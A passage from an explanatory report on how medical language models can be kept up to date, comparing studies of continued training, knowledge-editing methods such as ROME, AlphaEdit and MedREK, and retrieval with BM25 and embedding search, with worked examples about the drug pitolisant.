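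The wording of the later facts mattered most. In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten others. The model answered 44 to 48% of questions about the original fact correctly when the ten later facts were worded in varied ways, but only 8 to 9% when they were given as repeated statements. The wording of the original fact made no clear difference. A hospital that updated its model every month could therefore damage earlier updates with one batch of repeated statements.

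The model had only partly forgotten these facts. Even when it failed every question about a fact, the sentence stating that fact typically kept more than two thirds of the probability it had gained in training.

### Training on real guideline changes

*FineTuneBench* tested further training on real changes in medicine. Wu, Wu and Zou collected 125 of them from NEJM Guideline Watch and from UpToDate, a reference work for doctors. For each change, a language model wrote a direct question, such as the minimum age for pitolisant, and a short patient case that required the same knowledge. The team used the commercial fine-tuning services of OpenAI and Google, which let customers train a company's model on their own examples. Each model trained on 50 direct questions that it had not already answered in line with the new guidelines, going through them up to 20 times. The table shows the share of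 correct answers:

| Model | Direct questions used in training | Patient cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16% | 16% |

One update raised the age for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, from 60 to 75 years for adults without other conditions. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o correctly answered "75 years" when asked for the age directly. But when asked about a healthy 72-year-old woman, it recommended the vaccine, citing the old age limit of 60.

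The study's overall average for updates to existing knowledge, 19%, is lower than most of these results because it combines medicine with programming. The programming part required models to learn new names for software functions, and they averaged only about 6% on new tasks. The medical average was about 32%, or 40% for the three OpenAI models. Entirely new facts were easier to memorize. The OpenAI models learned to repeat every answer about recent news, and when the questions were reworded, they answered between 56% and 98% correctly. A journal version of the study appeared in *NEJM AI* in August 2025.

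These figures are a weak guide to what further training can achieve now. The models date from 2024, and with 50 cases per model, a score of 54% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The team reported the best result from any stage of training, which overstates the models' performance. On the other hand, training on a single question per fact is close to the method that failed in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Wu, Wu and Zou tried other ways of presenting facts, but only for the news questions, and even those presentations gave each fact in essentially one wording.

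### Rewriting the guidelines before training

Abonizio and colleagues applied the lesson about varied wording to 178 guidelines from Brazil's public health system, which came to about 5.4 million tokens after the team shortened the longest ones. Language models rewrote each guideline as paraphrases and encyclopedia-style articles, and for half of the guidelines they also wrote questions with detailed answers. This produced about 70 million tokens of synthetic text. The team then continued pretraining Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, on this text for three passes.

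Before training, the model correctly answered 27.9% of open questions on the guidelines that had no question-and-answer pairs in the training text.

| Training text | Written by one model | Written by four models |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 52.4% | 73.0% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 60.9% | 76.9% |
| Both | 65.4% | 83.8% |
| Both, plus questions and answers | 66.3% | 86.3% |

Abonizio and colleagues attribute the better results in the right-hand column to the greater variety of styles. But the four models together also wrote four times as much text as the single model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

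The trained model beat much larger models that had no special training on these guidelines. On the same open questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.0% and GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, scored 78.2%. The trained model did worse than both on true/false statements, where a single altered detail, such as a dose, could make a statement false. Continued pretraining raised the model's score on these from 59.4% to only 71.1%.

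The extra training also made the model more inclined to agree. Half of the statements were true, and the original model accepted 49.9% of all the statements. After continued pretraining on text from one writer model, it accepted 58.9%. A model that agrees too readily is more likely to confirm a wrong dose. Abonizio and colleagues largely corrected this with reinforcement learning, in which software rewarded the model for a correct verdict with an explanation. The final model accepted 53.0% of the statements and judged 83.9% correctly, compared with 79.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

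This is strong evidence that a model can learn a body of guidelines it barely knew before. The team did not test whether the model stopped giving recommendations that a newer guideline had replaced, so the result is weaker evidence that training can replace outdated knowledge.

Huang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B about current NCCN cancer recommendations and built training material from those it rejected and the answers it preferred instead. They presented the same updates in four types of exam question. Extended matching worked best. In this format, several patient cases share one list of possible answers, so the model has to distinguish between similar recommendations. It raised accuracy on cancer staging from 57.6% to 64.8%, while the other three formats reached 61.5% to 62.7%. Agreement with the largely outdated lung cancer answers in MedGUIDE fell from 33% to 23%.

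The seven-point gain is far smaller than the one in the Brazilian study, but the two gains come from different kinds of test. The Brazilian questions were drawn directly from the guidelines in the training text, while Huang and colleagues tested whether training on treatment guidelines made a model better at staging real patients.

### Protecting what the model already knows

The training that gave the Brazilian model its new knowledge also lowered its average score on five tests of other abilities, from 68.8% to 64.1%. The largest drop was in following instructions, from 79.7% to 69.3%. Researchers have tried several ways to limit such losses.

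In **replay**, developers mix older texts into the new training data, so that forgetting them raises the training loss. Web data provide some replay automatically. In the collections that Öncel and colleagues used, 60 to 70% of the pages came from addresses that were also in earlier collections. They think this is the main reason five of their six models also improved on older news. Abonizio and colleagues used general web text for half of their training data, but the average on other tests rose only from 64.1% to 64.3%, and the score on open guideline questions fell from 86.3% to 80.0%. The small benefit may be because the web text was mostly in English and the tests were mostly in Portuguese.

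A little replay may be enough to reduce fabrication. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a small number of known facts late in fine-tuning made models less likely to invent answers. But old medical texts also contain outdated advice. Replaying articles about pitolisant from 2020, for example, would teach the model again that the drug is only for adults, so developers would have to remove superseded recommendations first.

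**Low-rank adapters.** The usual method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a table of weights W, the model uses

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

where B and A are two much thinner tables and α controls the strength of the addition. The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains almost 17 million weights, but an adapter of rank 16 contains only about 131,000.

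Adapters save memory, and developers can remove one to restore the original model if an update turns out to be faulty. In Öncel and colleagues' study, adapters of rank 128 or more taught models almost as much recent news as full training did, and took about as long. The evidence that adapters prevent forgetting is weak. In the Brazilian study, the model trained with an adapter learned less than the fully trained one, scoring 77.1% on open guideline questions, and also forgot more, averaging 61.1% on the other tests. Kaplan and colleagues found that LoRA protected known facts barely better than ordinary fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues tried to make each new adapter interfere less with earlier ones, but the model retained about as much as it did without the change.

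**Merging.** Developers can train a copy of the model and then combine its weights with the original ones. One common formula, called SLERP, treats the two sets of weights as arrows and moves along the arc between them:

θ(t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] · θ_old + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] · θ_new

Ω is the angle between the arrows. The result is the old model at t = 0 and the new model at t = 1. Developers choose a value in between so that the result keeps the old model's ability to hold a conversation and gains some of the new knowledge.

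In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) used merging to adapt eight Qwen models to German medicine. They trained on up to 9.5 billion tokens of medical web pages and tested the models at 18 points during training. An LLM judge's preference for the adapted models' answers reached 90% of its final gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens. Scores on medical exam questions took 3.5 billion tokens to reach 90% of theirs. The early improvements were mostly in style, and medical knowledge improved later. On health conversations graded with criteria written by physicians, only two of the eight models finished above their original version. All the results are for merged models, so they don't show how much merging itself helped.

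**Training only some of the weights.** A language model's layers contain attention weights, which combine information from different words, and feed-forward weights, which earlier research links to the storage of facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention weights, the model still answered 93% of questions on known facts held out of training, but it learned only 1% of the new facts. Training only the feed-forward weights taught it 94% of the new facts but caused as much forgetting as training all the weights. Training only the attention weights is a good choice for changing a model's style without changing its knowledge, but neither option works for medical updates.

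Kaplan and colleagues had more success with self-distillation, which constrains the model's predictions and leaves all the weights free to change. They first trained the model briefly on known facts and saved a copy. During the rest of the training they minimized

L = L_task + λ · L_distill

L_task is the ordinary prediction loss, and L_distill grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the saved copy on the same texts. L_distill therefore discourages changes that the new facts don't require. With self-distillation, accuracy on the known facts fell by about two points from its peak, compared with 15 points in ordinary fine-tuning, and the model learned almost as many new facts. Self-distillation is the most promising of these methods, but the evidence comes from small general models learning isolated facts. A medical update often has to replace an old answer, and the penalty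 for departing from the old model could make that harder.

### Medical models and general models

Models trained further on medical texts do not always outperform the general models they came from, which suggests that such training is unreliable. In *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) compared medical and general models on published case challenges that the medical models had probably not seen in training. On cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30%, while the general model Llama 3 8B scored 64%. OpenBioLLM-70B and its general counterpart both scored about 74%. Some medical models did beat their general counterparts, such as Med42-70B, which scored 57% compared with 44% for Llama 2 70B.

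Results from 2026 are no more encouraging. On Huang and colleagues' staging test, the medical models MediTron-70B and HuatuoGPT-o1-70B scored 58.1% and 60.2%, only slightly above the much smaller general model Qwen3-4B before its update and well below Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the gap to the leading models exists because the medical models are built on older ones. Vladika and colleagues also found that their two biomedical models gave outdated verdicts about as often as the general ones.

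Medical adaptation has done better on narrow tasks. *Me-LLaMA*, an adapted version of Meta's Llama, reportedly beat GPT-4 on five of eight datasets after it was also trained for the specific tasks. The Brazilian model likewise beat general models on national guidelines that those models knew only in part. A hospital could reasonably expect further training to help with its own protocols, but it has little reason to expect a generally better assistant for doctors.

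Commercial medical products don't necessarily have an advantage either. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a comparison by NYU Langone researchers in which Gemini scored 97.4% on a test of medical knowledge, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate's AI tool 88.4%. But the two medical tools look up medical literature, so we can't learn much about further training from their scores.

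### The cost of retraining from scratch

Developers can avoid many of the problems of small updates by pretraining a new model on a fresh collection of text, but Öncel and colleagues call this prohibitively expensive. Engineers usually estimate six arithmetic operations per weight for each training token, so training Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens requires about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that completes 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 4.4 million hours, which would cost about $9 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That covers only the final training run, not staff, data or failed experiments, and the leading models of 2026 probably cost far more.

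Continued pretraining takes much less computation than the original pretraining. Öncel and colleagues used 6 billion selected tokens, 1/2,500 of the number Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 8B. In the two models for which they tracked progress, most of the improvement came in the first third of training. A lower-quality collection of web pages, almost seven times as large, added little.

A hospital can also wait for the next commercial model. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by the second half of 2026 researchers had also used GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5-mini and GPT-5.6, so new versions came out about every three months or more often. A new version doesn't always have a later knowledge cutoff, because developers can improve a model without repeating its pretraining. When they do repeat it, the training data still includes the old articles, which may again outnumber those that reflect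 recent changes.

Frequent releases also don't remove the delay between cutoff and release. Even if every new version had a cutoff seven months before its release, as GPT-4o did, a hospital that switched models every three months would always be using a model whose knowledge ended seven to ten months earlier. That delay may be acceptable for a guideline that changes every few years, but it is far too long for a drug that regulators have just withdrawn.

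## Can a single medical fact be corrected inside the model?

Knowledge editing can usually make a model repeat one new fact, but the model often fails to apply it to a patient's case, and a long series of corrections can ruin its other knowledge. *Beyond Memorization* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed medical test, found that most editing methods corrected the model's answers to fewer than half of the exam questions they targeted. Some other methods do much better on the targeted questions, but there is less evidence about how well they work on new cases. Editing also requires access to the model's internals, so a hospital could edit an open model such as Llama but not GPT-5.

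### A layer as a table of keys and values

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, investigated which layers of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recall facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal activity as it predicted "Seattle". They then ran the prompt again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which tends to stop the model from predicting "Seattle". In a third run, they kept the noise but restored the original activity at one layer and one token to see whether "Seattle" became likely again.

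Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activity of a single middle layer at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the feed-forward weights.

Meng and colleagues therefore treat a middle feed-forward layer as a table of keys and values. When the model processes the word "pitolisant", activity inside the layer forms a list of numbers, the key k. The layer multiplies k by a matrix of weights, W, to produce the value Wk, another list of numbers that makes some answers, such as "18 years", more likely. The same weights hold all the pairs, whereas a spreadsheet would have a separate row for each drug. W is therefore a compromise that gives roughly the right value for every key.

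### ROME's rank-one update

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, is the method that Meng and colleagues built on this idea. To change pitolisant's minimum age, it would take three steps:

1. Find the key, k_e, by averaging the layer's activity at the end of the word "pitolisant" over about 50 short random lead-in texts.
2. Search for a value, v_e, that makes the model answer "6 years". The search penalizes values that alter how the model completes "Pitolisant is a", so that the model still treats it as the same drug.
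3. Change W so that k_e produces v_e.

The third step uses the formula

W′ = W + (v_e − Wk_e)(C⁻¹k_e)ᵀ / (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e)

The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Of all the changes that link k_e to v_e, this one alters the outputs for the existing keys least, measured by squared error. The added matrix has rank one, meaning that it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. This structure can help identify edited layers (*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, 2025), so it might help a hospital check whether someone has altered a model it downloaded.

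Other drugs' outputs shift too. For any other key k, the output moves by the intended change, v_e − Wk_e, multiplied by

s(k) = (k_eᵀC⁻¹k) / (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e)

Suppose that keys have only two numbers and that C is the identity matrix, which leaves every key unchanged. Pitolisant has the key (1, 0), and a neighbouring drug has the key (0.8, 0.6). Then s = 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the neighbour's output shifts by 80% of the change intended for pitolisant. If the edit is meant to move pitolisant's output by (2, −1), it also moves the neighbour's by (1.6, −0.8). Whether the neighbour's answer changes depends on how much more likely that answer was than the alternatives before the edit. The output for a drug with the key (0, 1) doesn't shift, because s is 0.

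A realistic C reduces the problem for keys that are common in the sample. If the sample contains the neighbour's key nine more times, C becomes I + 9kkᵀ, and s falls from 0.8 to about 0.19. A rarely mentioned drug would hardly affect C, so it may get little protection.

### MEMIT, AlphaEdit and GRACE

ROME changes one fact by editing one layer of the model. MEMIT extends this method to many facts at once and spreads the edits over several successive layers.

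AlphaEdit adds protection for stored facts that should stay the same. It collects their keys, K₀, and computes a projection P that removes the part of any update that would act on them. An update Δ then changes the weights from W to W′ = W + ΔP. Because PK₀ = 0, the product W′K₀ equals WK₀, and the protected facts keep their old values.

In the two-number example, protecting the neighbour at (0.8, 0.6) leaves only updates at right angles to it. One of these makes the full intended change for pitolisant and none for the neighbour, but it makes −1.33 times that change for the drug at (0, 1), which ROME's update did not affect. Real keys have thousands of numbers, which leaves far more room for an update that disturbs little, but facts outside the protected set can still be damaged.

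GRACE leaves the model's weights unchanged and attaches a small memory to it. Each entry in the memory has a key, a new value and a radius. If a question produces a key within that radius of the entry's key, the memory supplies the new value. Otherwise the model works as before. In the example, pitolisant and its neighbour are 0.63 apart, so a radius of 0.5 leaves the neighbour unaffected, while a radius of 0.7 gives it the whole of pitolisant's new value. With a small radius, however, a reworded question about pitolisant may fall outside it and get the old answer.

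### Scoring an edit

Researchers mainly use three measures to judge an edit. Efficacy is the share of edited questions to which the model gives the new answer. Generalization is the share of questions it answers correctly when the same fact is asked about in other words or needed in a new clinical case. Locality, which Chen and colleagues call retention, is the share of unrelated questions whose answers stay the same. To test an edit to pitolisant's minimum age, a researcher might ask for the age directly, then describe a nine-year-old with narcolepsy, then ask about a different drug.

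Model editing has scored very high on general benchmarks. Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert false statements into GPT-2 XL, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Efficacy was 100% and generalization to reworded prompts was 96.4%. Locality, which they tested on closely related subjects, fell only from 78.1% to 75.4%. But they used a lenient standard, counting an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. They also warned that ROME was a research tool for editing one fact at a time, and that it edits a fact in only one direction.

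### Results on medical exam questions

Chen and colleagues built their test, MedEditBench, from two collections of medical exam questions. For each of three open models, they kept the questions that the model got wrong unaided but right when given the explanation. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then wrote new clinical cases that required the same facts, along with off-topic questions. The team kept the new cases that the model got wrong and the off-topic questions it got right. Before any edit, each model therefore scored 0% on the original questions (efficacy), 0% on the new cases (generalization) and 100% on the off-topic questions (retention).

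These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with one edit at a time. LoRA is fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter, and AnyEdit is a variant of MEMIT for longer texts.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 46.6% | 41.6% | 70.8% |
| ROME | 32.7% | 29.6% | 61.6% |
| MEMIT | 28.3% | 25.2% | 64.8% |
| GRACE | 36.0% | 29.2% | 80.7% |
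| AnyEdit | 36.6% | 25.5% | 78.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9% | 31.2% | 86.7% |

Efficacy was below 50% in 32 of the 36 results, which covered six methods, three models and two collections. The highest was 66%, for LoRA on Qwen2.5 7B.

Some of these scores may not reflect any learning. The exam questions have four options, and every model answered incorrectly before editing. An edit that only made the model answer at random would produce an efficacy of 25%, or 33% if the random choice excluded its original answer. ROME and MEMIT scored no higher than 33% on Llama 3.1 8B.

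Chen and colleagues contrast their results with the efficacy of over 90% that earlier studies reported on general benchmarks, and conclude that medical facts are harder to edit. The form of the test probably explains much of the gap. *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (Yi, Lever and colleagues, 2025) reports an efficacy of 98% for ROME on biomedical facts, tested with short questions such as "What is Diabetes treated by?" Chen and colleagues used much longer exam questions and asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering.

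When the team asked Llama 3.1 8B for the answer alone, without reasoning, efficacy rose from 32.7% to 52.8% for ROME and from 43.9% to 62.3% for AlphaEdit. An edit seems to make the new answer likely straight after the question, but reasoning can lead the model back to the old one. In one case, the team changed the answer from "amalgam" to "gold", but the model's explanation still followed its old reasoning and contradicted itself. Doctors will usually want the reasons for an answer, and many current models reason before they reply, so the lower figures are more relevant to practice. Asking for reasoning did help with unrelated questions, raising AlphaEdit's retention from 64.8% to 86.7%.

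### Editing in the reasons

Chen and colleagues tried to solve this by editing in an explanation together with the answer. They first give the model the question, the correct answer and the textbook explanation, and have it generate the reasoning step by step. The editing method then uses this text as its target. The combined score for efficacy, generalization and retention, averaged over the six methods, rose by 7.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.3 for Llama 3.2 3B and 6.3 for Qwen2.5 7B.

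The gains were largest for efficacy. On Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA's efficacy rose from 46.6% to 66.5% and its generalization from 41.6% to 50.3%, so the model still failed about half of the new cases. AlphaEdit's efficacy rose to 58.4%, but its generalization reached only 36.6% and its retention fell by eight points.

The model doesn't have to write the reasoning itself. Using the textbook explanation as the target produced part of the improvement. In five of six comparisons on a smaller set, explanations by DeepSeek-V3 worked better than the model's own. Chen and colleagues still recommend self-written explanations because they let a hospital keep sensitive data on its own computers.

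### A hundred edits in a row

A hospital would need to make many edits over the years. Chen and colleagues applied 100 in succession, using self-written explanations as targets, and then tested Llama 3.1 8B on general abilities:

| Test | Before editing | After AlphaEdit | After MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 77.9% | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| Factual recall (TriviaQA) | 51.9% | 48.4% | 0.0% |
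| Everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) | 79.2% | 78.5% | 25.9% |

After 50 edits, MEMIT had reduced the first two scores to zero, and the model was producing random punctuation. ROME caused the same kind of collapse in Llama 3.2 3B. LoRA, one of the best methods for single edits, scored near zero on the medical questions after 50 to 100 edits.

AlphaEdit does more harm than its arithmetic score suggests. On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams, Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.5 points in medical subjects and 3.3 in the others after 100 AlphaEdit edits. Qwen2.5 7B lost 28.3 points in medical subjects, although its arithmetic score rose slightly. MEMIT's early damage was also greater in medicine, with Llama 3.2 3B losing 31 points in medical subjects and 10 in the others after only 20 edits with bare answers. Larger losses in medicine would be expected if medical facts have similar keys, as in the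 example of the two drugs. A hospital that tested an edited model only on general abilities could miss most of the harm.

### Correcting an error and replacing an old fact

MedEditBench tests whether an edit can correct a wrong exam answer, which is a different task from replacing a fact that has changed. One question is which stain doctors use to diagnose granular dystrophy, a disease of the cornea. A model may get this wrong because it never learned the answer. But a model that gives the former age limit for pitolisant learned it from texts that were correct at the time, and that limit may be harder to replace. Chen and colleagues mention new drug approvals as a use for their method, but they did not test any.

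A real update also tends to change several linked facts. To reflect pitolisant's approval for children, an editor would have to change the minimum age, add the children's doses and leave the adult dose alone. ROME edits in one direction, so the link from patient to drug would need another edit.

ROME takes its key from the subject's name, so most of these edits would use almost the same key. Storing a new value for the dose could therefore replace the one stored for the age, because ROME doesn't check that the earlier edit still works when it searches for the new value. Overwriting the old age limit could also make the model worse at saying what the label allowed in 2022, and models already answer that kind of question badly.

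### Fine-tuning as an editor

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, argue that fine-tuning can edit facts well and that earlier studies organized it badly. In those studies, researchers trained the model on one fact at a time until the model had learned it, and never returned to earlier facts. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set of facts several times in small batches.

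The team compared the two procedures on Llama 3 8B with 1,000 general facts in five groups. When the model learned the facts one after another, it then gave the new answer for 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first, because later facts had overwritten earlier ones. With repeated passes through the whole set, it reached at least 97% in every group. Larger batches also did less damage to the model's other abilities.

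Yang and colleagues then trained different parts of three models to find out which worked best. Training almost any part of any layer taught the new facts, which fits poorly with the idea that facts sit mainly in the middle feed-forward layers. It also conflicts with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that a model learned almost no new facts when they trained only its attention weights, although Kaplan's team used far more facts and mixed them with known ones. The parts differed more in their side effects. For Llama 3 8B, Yang's team chose a single feed-forward matrix in a late layer.

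In tests on 930 medical edits from MedEditBench, three models edited with the resulting method gave the new answer to about 98% of the edited questions, while the best competing method reached 71% on one model and less on the other two. The average score on five general tests rose slightly for one model and fell by at most 3.4 points for the others.

This is the strongest result for editing a large set of medical facts, but it measures only efficacy. Yang and colleagues did not report results on MedEditBench's new clinical cases, and the edited questions had no reworded versions. When they made 3,000 edits from each of three general collections, efficacy was about 99%, but generalization ranged from 12% to 76% depending on the model and the collection. The lowest generalization scores came from a collection that puts irrelevant text before each question. Doctors' questions often include irrelevant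 details, so this weakness could matter in practice. FineTuneBench is another reason for caution, because even its best fine-tuned model could apply far fewer guideline changes to patient cases than it could recite.

The method scales well. Yang and colleagues made 100,000 general edits to Qwen2.5 72B, which then gave the new answer to 99.8% of the edited questions and 57.6% of reworded versions. They suggest adding each new fact to a growing list and training on the whole list again, which is practical because their method needed about a second or less per edit on the smaller models. Editing this way is hard to distinguish from the continual training that hospitals or developers might do anyway.

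### Edits in a searchable memory

*MedREK* (Xia, Lin and colleagues, 2025) keeps edits in a searchable memory instead of changing the model's weights. For each edit, the software stores a key computed from the fact's subject and relation, such as "multiple carboxylase deficiency" and "treatment". It also turns the complete fact into a few lists of numbers that work like extra words in front of a question. The software then computes a key for each user question and finds the most similar stored key. It adds that fact's lists to the question only if the similarity passes a learned threshold.

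The difficulty is again that medical facts resemble one another. When asked which drug interacts with clofedanol, an earlier system of this type, RECIPE, retrieved an entry about camostat. In the largest set of edits that Xia and colleagues examined, 51% of RECIPE's entries had a key whose cosine similarity to at least one other entry's key was above 0.6. For example, the keys (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8. MedREK reduces the confusion by using the same small network to compute keys for questions and stored facts.

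With 100 edits to the medical model Meditron-7B, these were the scores on the team's own test, MedVersa:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedREK | 74.5% | 70.5% | 99.5% |
| MEMIT | 70.3% | 49.2% | 89.7% |
| RECIPE | 57.9% | 57.4% | 84.2% |

MEMIT did not collapse here, probably because Xia and colleagues applied all 100 edits as one batch, as its designers intended, while Chen and colleagues applied edits one after another. MedREK's advantage is clearest on reworded and unrelated questions. On a second test, mostly about drugs, it found the right entry for 99.7% of the edited questions, but efficacy was only 78%. In most failures, then, the model did not produce the stored answer even though the search had found it.

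The edits in MedVersa are deliberately false. For example, one changes the treatment for multiple carboxylase deficiency from biotin, which is correct, to thiamine. False targets guarantee that the model has not already learned the answer and must abandon an established one, which makes them closer to a reversal in medicine than MedEditBench's exam errors are. But the model's other knowledge still supports biotin, while a genuine update often has related evidence in its favour. MedVersa also tests generalization only with rewordings, such as "therapeutic management" for "treatment", so the results provide little evidence about new patients.

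### Rare diseases and medical images

Editing might be most useful for rare diseases, which models know least about. Yi and colleagues took over 100,000 facts from SNOMED CT, a large database of clinical terms, and counted how many PubMed papers mentioned both the subject and the answer. They called a fact rare if fewer than ten papers did. ROME's efficacy was 98.0% for rare facts and 98.7% for those with at least 1,000 papers, so rarity hardly affected whether the model could repeat an edit. Generalization was somewhat lower for rare facts, 68.4% compared with 72.5%.

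Yi and colleagues attribute much of the models' difficulty with rare facts to questions with several correct answers, which made up 90.4% of the rare group. High blood pressure, for example, is associated with heart disease, stroke and kidney disease. A standard edit strengthens one answer and does nothing to preserve the others. Part of the difficulty may also come from the scoring, which can mark a different valid answer as wrong. Either way, the problem extends to treatments, since a new approval usually adds a drug to the existing options.

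In *MedMKEB*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested edits to models that answer questions about medical images. Their 6,987 questions cover X-rays, tissue samples and other types of image, and each edit replaces the correct answer with a similar wrong one. MEND, a method that trains a small extra network to predict the weight changes needed, had an efficacy of 98 to 100% on six models. It also did well when the team reworded the question or substituted another image of the same condition.

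The same models did badly on portability, which measures whether a model can combine the edited fact with another fact. If an edit changes the diagnosis for an image, a portability question might be about something that follows from the new diagnosis. MEND scored 16 to 47% on these questions, and the best result for any method was 62%. The models may have lacked the second fact in some cases, so the scores may understate how well the edits worked. On medical models the best score was only 42%, from IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights.

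## How does retrieval give a model current medical knowledge?

With retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents, the knowledge base, whenever someone asks a question, and copies the most relevant passages into the prompt. Replacing a document updates the system without changing the model's weights. In the study closest to a real update, physicians judged whether GPT-4's advice on hepatitis B agreed with a guideline published days earlier. They found agreement 51% of the time when the model answered without the guideline and 91% when it was given the guideline. The results are less impressive when a program has to find the right passage itself.

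### Choosing and splitting the documents

Someone first chooses which documents the program can search. For *A multi-query, multimodal, receiver-augmented solution to extract contemporary cardiology guideline information* (2025), Radke, Diller and colleagues used guidelines that the European Society of Cardiology had published since 2015, and kept only the newest one on each topic. Choosing documents this way is already part of the updating, because the program can't retrieve an older guideline that was left out. For pitolisant, the obvious document to include is the current label, FDA's *WAKIX (pitolisant) tablets, for oral use* (2026).

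Software then extracts the text and splits it into passages, often called chunks. In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) split two German guidelines, on narrowed neck arteries and acute stroke, into 770 passages of at most 1,024 characters. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) split a German guideline on oral cancer into passages of about 400 tokens. Neighbouring passages shared 64 tokens, so a cut was less likely to separate a recommendation from its conditions.

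Short passages are easier to match to a question and take up less of the prompt, but they can leave out a condition stated elsewhere. The section on children's doses in the pitolisant label sets a maximum of 17.8 mg a day for children under 40 kg. A separate section halves that maximum to 8.9 mg for children with poor kidney function. Three more sections do the same for children who have moderate liver disease, take certain other drugs, or break pitolisant down slowly. If the program retrieves only the first section for a 30 kg child with poor kidney function, the model may recommend twice the permitted dose while quoting the current label correctly.

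Tables and flowcharts also cause problems, and unreadable tables were one source of error in the neurovascular study. Radke's team kept each table whole, stored each passage with its chapter headings, and used a model that can read images to describe the flowcharts in words.

### Searching by words or by meaning

The older way to search is to match words. The standard formula, BM25, gives each passage D a score for a question Q:

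score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) · f(q, D) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(q, D) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / L)]

The sum runs over the words q in the question. f(q, D) is the number of times a word occurs in the passage, |D| is the passage's length, L is the average length, and k₁ and b are settings, often 1.2 and 0.75. IDF(q) measures how rare a word is. If n of the N passages contain it, a common version is

IDF(q) = ln[1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)]

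Suppose that 20 of 10,000 passages contain "pitolisant" and 4,000 contain "children". Their weights are then 6.2 and 0.9, so a passage that names the drug scores much higher than one that only mentions children. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. In a passage of average length, one "pitolisant" adds 6.2 and three add 9.7 in total.

BM25 fails when the question and the document use different words. A parent might ask how much pitolisant a sleepy nine-year-old can take, but the opening sentence of the label's section on children's doses uses "Wakix", "EDS" (excessive daytime sleepiness) and "pediatric patients" instead.

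The alternative is an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers. Its developers train it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The program converts the question in the same way and looks for the passages with the highest cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| · |p|)

Searching with embeddings can connect "sleepy nine-year-old" with "EDS in pediatric patients", but it can mix up closely related subjects. In the neurovascular study, which used embeddings for its main test, the search confused neck artery surgery with stent placement.

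Studies disagree about whether BM25 or embedding search is better. Vach and colleagues tested five search methods on 384 questions. BM25 placed the right passage among its first five results for 82.0% of the questions, compared with 78.4% for the best embedding model and 34.1% for the worst. However, a language model had written each question from the passage the search was supposed to find, and probably reused some of its wording, which favours BM25. Li and Zhu (2026), in *MRAG*, measured the final answers and found that embedding search did better. GPT-3.5 answered 68.7% of questions about research findings correctly with passages from an embedding search and 61.3% with passages from BM25. On US medical exam questions, the figures were 67.3% and 62.1%.

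A system can also use both. Vollmer's team combined the two lists with reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each passage by adding up 1/(60 + rank) across the lists. A passage that comes third on both lists scores 2/63, or 0.0317, while one that comes first on one list and eighth on the other scores 1/61 + 1/68, or 0.0311. A second model, called a reranker, then read the question together with each of the 20 best passages and reordered them. The top five went into the prompt, and for 92% of the questions they included the right part of the guideline.

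### Answering with citations

The prompt now contains the question, the chosen passages and instructions. Radke's team told the model to answer only from the passages, cite its sources, and prefer newer text to older, because a new guideline can override part of an older one on a related topic.

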